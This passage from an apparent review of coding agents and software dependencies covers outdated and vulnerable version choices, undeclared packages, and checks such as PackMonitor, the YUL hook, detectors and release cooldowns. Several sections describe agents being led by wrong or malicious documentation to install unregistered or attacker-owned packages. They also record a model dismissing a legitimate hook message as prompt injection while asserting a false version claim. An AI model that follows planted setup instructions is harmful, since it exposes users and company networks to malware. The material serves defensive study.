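| Cursor | 1,541 | 10.6% | 3.7 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 2.7% | 3.1 |

Codex wrote almost two-thirds of the pull requests but changed dependencies far less often than the other four agents. People use the agents in different ways and may give Codex smaller tasks, so the difference may not come from the models. Any rate per pull request in this collection mostly reflects Codex as people used it in 2025. It could be several times too low for the other four agents, and newer agents may differ again.

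### Packages missing from the manifest

Counting manifest entries also misses packages that an agent uses but never declares. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), 13% of agent-generated projects imported at least one package missing from their manifests. In Python, the undeclared packages were often lxml (which reads XML and HTML), python-dotenv (which loads settings from a file) and bcrypt (which protects stored passwords).

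A program may still run when its list of dependencies omits a package it needs, because another dependency may bring that package in. A Python project that declared three dependencies typically loaded 37 packages when it ran. But a program that relies on another dependency to bring in a package can stop working when that dependency changes.

An agent using pip can easily install a package without recording it as a dependency. If the program stops because `bcrypt` is missing, the agent can run `pip install bcrypt` and get the program working. But unless the agent also adds `bcrypt` to `requirements.txt`, a colleague who installs the project from that file will get the original error.

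*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) found that agents could often repair a project until it ran, but still left out dependencies the code needed or declared ones it didn't. The rates varied considerably between agents and ecosystems. Installing the project from its manifest in an empty environment and running the tests there can reveal missing dependencies, but unnecessary ones need a separate check.

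### Known flaws in the versions agents choose

Singla and colleagues also checked whether the versions in the manifests had known vulnerabilities. They counted only vulnerabilities that were public before the pull request, so its author could have known about them. Of the 37,574 dependencies that agents added or moved to another version, 924 (2.46%) had such a vulnerability, compared with 659 of 40,110 (1.64%) for humans.

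The rates don't show that a person would have chosen better on the same task. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared agents and humans in this collection. Both worked mostly on new features and bug fixes, but after those, agents did more documentation and tests, while humans did more build work and chores, a label that often covers routine dependency updates. A person who updates packages to remove flaws will end up with fewer flaws. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may differ and use the human figures only as context.

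The difference in tasks matters even more for their net figures. Agents removed 826 vulnerable dependencies and introduced 924, while humans removed 1,975 and introduced 659. The human total may include more pull requests meant to remove vulnerable packages. Some of the "human" work may also have involved AI, since the collection identifies agents by their accounts, labels and commit data, which wouldn't show that a developer had pasted in code from a chatbot.

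A fairer comparison would give agents and people the same requests in copies of the same projects. If that isn't possible, researchers could compare only pull requests of the same type, such as new features, in the same programming language.

Agents and humans both introduced about 0.8 critical flaws per 100 dependencies, so the agents did worse only on less severe flaws. But the agents' choices were harder to repair. In 36.8% of their vulnerable choices, the nearest release without a known flaw had a different major version, compared with 12.9% for humans. The agents may have recalled old major versions from training, or they may have matched what the project already used.

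A fixed release existed for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices, so a lookup at the time could have prevented most of them. But the paper doesn't explain which release it checked when a manifest gave a range of versions. If it checked the lowest, a fresh install would have fetched a fixed release for some of the 924 vulnerable choices. This could also affect the figures for humans.

The 2.46% is far lower than the rates in PinTrace, where 36.70% to 55.70% of answers that gave versions in comments included a vulnerable release. Much of that gap comes from the methods, because PinTrace left out packages with a clean history, scored whole answers instead of single packages, and included flaws that became public after the model's training. Comparing the two results therefore can't show how much safer agents are than models without tools.

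### How often agents declare an outdated release

*YUL*, a November 2026 paper from KTH Royal Institute of Technology, reports a controlled test with recent models. The paper mainly presents a tool that blocks outdated dependencies, but it first measures how often agents declare such dependencies without any blocking.

The researchers took the ten most-downloaded packages from each of six ecosystems and wrote a one-line task for each package with the help of a coding agent. Each task described a feature without naming a package. The NumPy task, for example, was to create a new Python project for heavy calculations with arrays and matrices. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted all 60 tasks three times.

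A dependency was outdated if its declaration did not allow the newest stable release as of October 2, 2026. If the newest version of requests is 2.34.2, then `requests==2.31.0` is outdated but `requests>=2.31.0` is not, since it allows 2.34.2. The definition ignores a release's age, so a version replaced the day before counts the same as one from 2023.

The table counts only runs in which the agent declared the package that the task was based on.

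| Ecosystem | Outdated, Claude Opus 5.5 | Outdated, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The totals depend heavily on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests. These jobs use shared components, which developers declare by typing a name and version into a file, with no package manager command to look up the version. Both agents always wrote old major versions from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the newest release was 7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

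The Maven results show how much looking up versions can help. Opus checked Maven Central before writing pom.xml in 24 of 30 runs. DeepSeek did so in 14, mostly to find the version of the Spring Boot framework. For other packages, DeepSeek usually relied on memory. In all three runs of one task, it declared version 5.11.4 of the testing library JUnit Jupiter, although the newest was 6.1.3.

But a lookup didn't always produce the newest version. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date. In another run, it found version 26.7.0 of a MySQL package, the newest release and the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

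In the other four ecosystems, agents mostly used commands such as `go get`, `cargo add`, `npm install` and `uv add`, which find the newest release and write it to the manifest, so the agents don't need to remember a version. This is probably the main reason the Python results look so much better than PinTrace's, where the models had no tools and the typical version in a comment was about two to three years old at the time of the study. The models also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tools. Running the same model on the same tasks with and without a terminal would isolate it.

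Some of the outdated choices were sensible. Both agents declared an old release of a Go package because newer ones needed a later version of Go than the machine had. In a Maven task with a Kotlin project for Java 7, both usually chose an old Kotlin release that still supported Java 7. DeepSeek found one by trying older and older releases until the project built. Under the paper's definition, an agent that keeps the project working this way scores worse than one that breaks it with the newest release.

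The zeros for npm and PyPI are less certain than they look. Opus declared the expected npm package in only three of the ten tasks, in all three runs of each, and declared no dependency in the other seven. Three tasks are far too few to show that a problem never happens. Repeated runs of a task also mostly gave the same result, so Opus's 146 runs represent about 49 separate cases.

The 29% and 39% also depend on the test's mix of ecosystems, which included 30 GitHub Actions runs per agent but only eight or nine for npm. A real project will have a different mix. These agents will probably add few outdated packages to a small new Python program, but the versions they choose for an automated test job on GitHub are worth checking every time.

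Installing the newest release can also be risky. An agent that ran `uv add litellm` on the morning of March 24, 2026, could have installed the malicious release, possibly without anyone approving the command.

### When documentation supplies the package name

Agents get package names from training data and from the setup instructions they follow in a project or on a website. Those instructions can be wrong or malicious. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, found that agents are far better at noticing suspicious package names than suspicious sources (the servers that packages come from).

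In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had found 120 websites whose documentation for AI agents referred to packages or internet domains nobody had registered. Agents inside company networks had installed packages named in such references. Possible causes of these references include typing errors, renamed packages and text that a model invented.

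The name react-codeshift spread in a similar way, through instructions that people copied from one project to another. Tests that count the names a model invents in response to a question don't cover these cases. A model that never invents a name can still install a package under a made-up name if the documentation tells it to and somebody has registered that name.

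## Ways to check a package and choose a version before installing

Before installing a package, a user has to find out whether it exists, whether it is the intended one, how recent the release is, whether it has known flaws and whether it works. A check that helps with one of these questions can miss problems with the others or even make them worse. For example, `pip install tabula` would pass a registry lookup because that package exists, and the malicious LiteLLM release would also have passed at 11:00 UTC on March 24, 2026.

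### Restricting a model to names that exist

pip looks up every name anyway, which is why an invented name normally produces an error. *PackMonitor* describes a tool, also called PackMonitor, that stops a model from writing such a name at all. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and gives each possible next token a score. PackMonitor changes the scores in three steps:

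1. It follows the answer and does nothing until the model writes `pip install` in a code block.
2. From there, it compares each possible next token with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI. If a token would make it impossible to complete any name on the list, PackMonitor sets its score to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero.
3. It allows a space or line break only after a complete name.

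In tests with 1,000 rounds per model, five small open models from 2023 and 2024 invented 3.25% to 8.39% of the package names they recommended. With PackMonitor, the rate was zero for all five, and the average answer took 7% to 28% longer (0.06 to 0.58 seconds).

The zeros follow from the design, but other methods didn't reach zero. Adding real package names to the prompt left rates of 3.33% to 5.94%, and asking the models to check their own answers left rates of 1.95% to 7.55%. In a separate test, extra training cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on a set of programming exercises fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

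PackMonitor ensures that a suggested package name is on a list of real packages, but the package may still be the wrong one. In the paper's example, a model suggests `google-protobuf` for Protocol Buffers, a data format from Google. The real package is `protobuf`. Once the model has written `google-`, PackMonitor allows only real names that begin that way, such as `google-cloud-storage`. The user then gets the wrong package, which is arguably worse than getting an error message.

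The study didn't test whether the recommended packages suited the tasks. It covered only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not requirements.txt files or coding agents. The method also needs access to the model's token scores, so OpenAI could add it to ChatGPT but users could not.

### Finding out whose package it is

An existence check can't catch an invented package name once an attacker has registered it, because the lookup then succeeds. The next update of PackMonitor's list would add the attacker's package to the permitted names. An older list would exclude it, but would also exclude every legitimate package published after the list was made.

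The detector that Raj and Sahu published in August 2026 has two layers. The first flags names that are missing from PyPI. The second examines packages that exist, using eight features of the name, the number of listed maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. If either layer still flags a name after the model's one retry, the system passes the request to a larger model.

Of 300 requests, 228 (76%) ended with no flagged package name. The larger model succeeded on only 14 of the 85 requests it received. Both models belonged to Meta's Llama family and often produced the same nonexistent package names, so a model from another company might have helped more.

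The detector's error rates are uncertain because each test set contained only 2 to 12 bad names. Raj and Sahu report F1 scores of 0.83 to 1.00 for the second layer. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad names that the detector catches, and 1 is perfect. With two bad names, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 1.

No false-alarm rate is available from everyday use. In the 300-request test, 30% or more of the flags may have been false alarms caused by correct import names such as `pil`. Checking import statements separately from install commands would avoid many of these, since an import doesn't install anything.

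In Raj and Sahu's tests, a much simpler rule that flags any package with no listed maintainer and no GitHub link did as well as the second layer. This also means an attacker could get past the detector by adding a GitHub link, which anyone can do. They didn't test packages with convincing metadata.

It often helps to start from the project's official documentation or source code and follow its link to the registry. Going from the registry to the project is less reliable, because a fake package can link to the real project. Documentation can still be wrong, as in the MikroORM case.

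An attacker can also publish a malicious release of a legitimate package. pnpm, another package manager for JavaScript, has an optional `trustPolicy` setting that can make it refuse a release with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier releases had, according to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*. This could stop an attacker who uses a stolen password to publish from a laptop, but probably not one who controls the project's usual build system.

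The hashes (checksums) in a lockfile only show whether a file has changed since the hash was recorded. They protect against later tampering, but not against a malicious release that the lockfile already records. With `--require-hashes`, pip requires a hash for every package.

### Checking versions as an agent writes them

*YUL* presents a tool of the same name that looks up the newest release of each dependency a coding agent declares. The tool runs as a hook, a program that the harness starts before the agent writes a file or runs a command.

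Suppose an agent tries to save this requirements.txt file, adapted from the paper:

```text
numpy==1.26.4
pandas<3
numpyfast==0.3
```

YUL looks up all three packages before the agent writes the file to disk. In the example, the newest releases are NumPy 2.5.4 and pandas 3.0.6, and numpyfast doesn't exist. YUL blocks the file and sends the agent instructions to use NumPy 2.5.4, change the pandas range to `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0` and replace numpyfast with a real package. It checks the next attempt the same way. It also blocks install commands that pin an old version, but allows `npm install react` because that fetches the newest release.

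With YUL active, agents tried to declare an outdated version of the expected package in 96 of 292 valid runs. In 91 of those 96, they ended up declaring the newest release (39 of 42 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 52 of 54 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). GitHub Actions and Maven accounted for 83 of the 91, so the benefit was much smaller where agents already used commands that find the newest release.

Two of the five failures involved a section of a Rust manifest that YUL doesn't read, and one was a deliberate choice of an older release for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as a possible prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model. The suggested releases were not in DeepSeek's training data, and in one run its reasoning included the false claim that "v7 doesn't exist".

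Claude expressed no such suspicion, probably because Claude Code labels the message as hook feedback and instructs the model to treat hook feedback as the user's. OpenCode, the harness for DeepSeek, returned the message as an error and didn't explain where it came from.

The paper gives no figures for extra time or cost. Since each of the 91 corrected runs included at least one blocked attempt, at least 31% of valid runs needed another try. Failed runs did not obviously become more common with YUL. One DeepSeek run with it stopped to ask a question, and one without it timed out. But a run counted as corrected if it ended on the newest release, whether or not the finished program worked.

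That gap is serious because YUL treats every older release as a mistake. It checks every dependency in the manifest, so an agent that adds one package to an established project might have to upgrade 20 others that the developers pinned on purpose. If an agent had written the safe pin `litellm==1.80.0` during the March attack, YUL would have blocked it and recommended the malicious release.

The paper argues that telling an agent to use the newest release is too weak because the agent can ignore the instruction, but it didn't test that claim. Comparing YUL with a one-line instruction to look up every version would show how much the hook adds.

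Other checks run when a package is being installed. *YUL* describes two tools, Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, that block packages listed in a malware database but accept old releases. It also describes a hook by Bagmar and Saraf that rejects `pip install` commands naming misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable packages. The hook caught 10 of their 11 attack scenarios.

Such checks can't help with GitHub Actions, which has no install command, but they would leave a deliberately pinned old version alone if it had no known problem. The two kinds of check can be combined, since YUL reads what the agent declares and a guard can examine what the package manager is about to download.

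### Waiting before installing a new release

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes the package manager ignore releases younger than a set age. Larson explains in *Relative “Dependency Cooldowns” in pip v26.0 with crontab* that this gives people time to find and remove malware, which sometimes takes manual work.

Package managers added this feature quickly. Willison lists six that did so or extended an existing option between September 2025 and January 2026. The current settings differ:

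| Package manager | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge`, in minutes | 1,440 (one day) |
| npm | `min-release-age`, in days | off |
| pip 26.1 | `--uploaded-prior-to=P7D` for seven days | not part of a plain `pip install` |

pnpm turned on the one-day wait by default in version 11. It covers transitive dependencies too, but by default pnpm still installs a newer release if no other version fits the requested range. If the user sets the waiting period explicitly, pnpm stops with an error instead. For pip, InfoQ (2026) quotes the developer Richard Si recommending the option as protection against attacks on dependencies.

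Waiting one day before installing a new release would have been enough to avoid the malicious releases of LiteLLM, telnyx and axios, which were all available for less than four hours. pnpm's documentation suggests that most malicious releases disappear within an hour. But according to OpenSSF's listing for another October 2026 talk, nobody had yet used evidence to work out how long the wait should be. The speakers planned to estimate it from records of past npm malware.

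A waiting period also gives some protection against slopsquatting, because a package published yesterday has no release old enough to install. But an attacker can register the name and wait, and malware in a package that few people use may take longer to find than malware in LiteLLM.

The main drawback of a waiting period is that security fixes arrive late. With a seven-day wait, new installs of Django would have kept fetching 6.0.1 until February 10, 2026, a week after six flaws in that version became public.

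The same delay can block automatic security fixes. `npm audit fix` normally replaces releases that have known vulnerabilities. According to npm's *Config*, if the fixed release is too new, npm keeps the vulnerable one, prints a warning and exits with an error code. The user can then exempt the package by name, but this also exempts its later releases until someone removes the exemption. pnpm can exempt a single version, which is safer because the delay would still apply to a later malicious release.

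Programs that update dependencies automatically need the same rule. Renovate, for example, passes its waiting period to npm when it generates a lockfile. Otherwise, an update to a month-old package could bring in a transitive dependency published that morning.

### Avoiding releases with known flaws

Telling models to avoid vulnerable releases barely helped in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*. For each package, the researchers also looked up the newest release with no known CVEs, or the one with the fewest if every release had some, and added its version number to the prompt that asks for versions in comments.

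The first three columns of figures below give the share of library uses with a known flaw on the Stack Overflow questions. The last three give the share of BigCodeBench tasks that passed their tests.

| Model | Flawed, original prompt | Flawed, told to avoid CVEs | Flawed, given a version | Passed, original prompt | Passed, told to avoid CVEs | Passed, given a version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
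| GPT-5.4 | 40.51% | 38.39% | 9.98% | 48.62% | 46.82% | 46.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.58% | 46.55% | 11.99% | 7.32% | 23.62% | 45.87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.13% | 42.76% | 12.83% | 18.23% | 23.62% | 52.22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.78% | 44.61% | 20.83% | 13.54% | 28.73% | 42.38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 32.85% | 32.23% | 22.17% | 16.16% | 15.75% | 41.11% |

Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 to avoid CVEs made their code pass more tests. This may have led the models to name somewhat newer releases, which install more easily on Python 3.12 but can still have known vulnerabilities.

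Supplying a version worked much better, reducing the share of flawed releases to between 9.98% and 22.17%. Nine of the ten models also passed far more tests. The exception was GPT-5.4, which had already named mostly installable releases.

However, the tests may not have covered the same tasks. The percentages for supplied versions fit a total of 630 tasks, compared with 724 for the original prompt. This difference can't explain the large gains, because even if all 53 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally passed were among the 630, its original rate would have been only 8.4%. But it means GPT-5.4's small drop may not be real.

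Some flawed releases remained because 8.67% of the packages had no clean release. The paper also attributes some to packages that the models added themselves, for which the prompt supplied no version. This is plausible, but the paper's evidence is that every model's rate of flawed releases exceeded 8.67%. That rate is a share of uses, while 8.67% is a share of packages, so one popular package with no clean release could push the rate above 8.67% by itself.

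The researchers then added descriptions of up to 20 functions from each supplied release. The share of tasks passed changed by −4.0 to +1.9 points, depending on the model. They had chosen the functions by searching with the words of the question, which often describe the goal rather than the functions the code needs. Better-chosen documentation might help more, as it did on GitChameleon 2.0.

A tool should do the work of looking up known vulnerabilities. The paper recommends checking versions against the OSV database or using pip-audit, which compares Python packages with published vulnerabilities. npm runs a similar check by default when it installs packages. These checks miss flaws that nobody has published, including malware in the first hours after its release, and most don't show whether the program uses the faulty function.

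### Checking that the packages work together

A package manager can check only the compatibility requirements that package authors have declared, which is why pip accepts pandas 1.5.3 together with NumPy 2 even though they are incompatible. Running the program in a fresh environment reveals that kind of problem. Tests can also reveal wrong results, but only in the parts of the program that they run.

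A Python virtual environment is enough to test compatibility, but it doesn't isolate malware. An unfamiliar package is safer to test in a container or on a separate machine, with no passwords or access keys stored there.

### One request from suggestion to lockfile

Suppose a project runs on Python 3.12 and lists its packages in requirements.txt. A user asks for code that extracts tables from PDF files, and the assistant suggests `pip install tabula`.

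1. Confirm the package. The PDF tool's official documentation gives the name `tabula-py`, not `tabula`. It also mentions that tabula-py needs Java, which pip can't install from PyPI.

2. Find a version that fits the project. This command asks pip to work out the installation without carrying it out:

```text
pip install --dry-run --only-binary=:all: --uploaded-prior-to=P7D -r requirements.txt tabula-py
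```

   pip takes the existing constraints into account and ignores files uploaded in the past seven days. The `--only-binary` option stops it from building packages from source, which could run their code before anyone has checked them. If no combination fits, the user can look for another package or decide whether to relax a constraint.

3. Record the result in a draft lockfile. It should contain the exact version and hash of every package, including transitive dependencies. InfoQ describes pip's support for the lockfile format pylock.toml as experimental, so a project may prefer a tool such as uv.

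4. Check the locked versions for published flaws, for example with pip-audit. If tabula-py or one of its dependencies has one, look for a fixed release. If the fix is less than seven days old, the user has to weigh the known flaw against the risk of a very new release, and may decide to make an exception.

5. Install from the draft lockfile in a fresh environment and run the project's tests, plus a new one that extracts a table from a sample PDF. If Java is missing, this test will fail even though pip installed everything correctly.

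6. Save the manifest and lockfile with the code. If a test failed and the user changed a version, steps 4 and 5 have to be repeated first, since the new version may have different flaws or dependencies.

A coding agent with access to the project and the internet can do most of this, although a person should still approve an unfamiliar package or an exception to the waiting period. A chat assistant without tools can't look up which release is newest, who owns the package name now or which flaws have become public since its training. It also can't run the tests or see the project unless the user pastes in the relevant files.

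The assistant can still give a better answer than `pip install tabula`. It may have learned from its training data that the package is called `tabula-py`, that the code imports it as `tabula` and that it needs Java. It can also ask for the user's Python version and requirements.txt, and provide the commands for the checks above.

An assistant that can't look up releases should normally leave out the exact version or make clear that the number comes from memory. If it can identify the earliest release that the code needs, it can give that as a minimum and name the function that requires it. The user can then check the minimum in the documentation and let pip choose the release.
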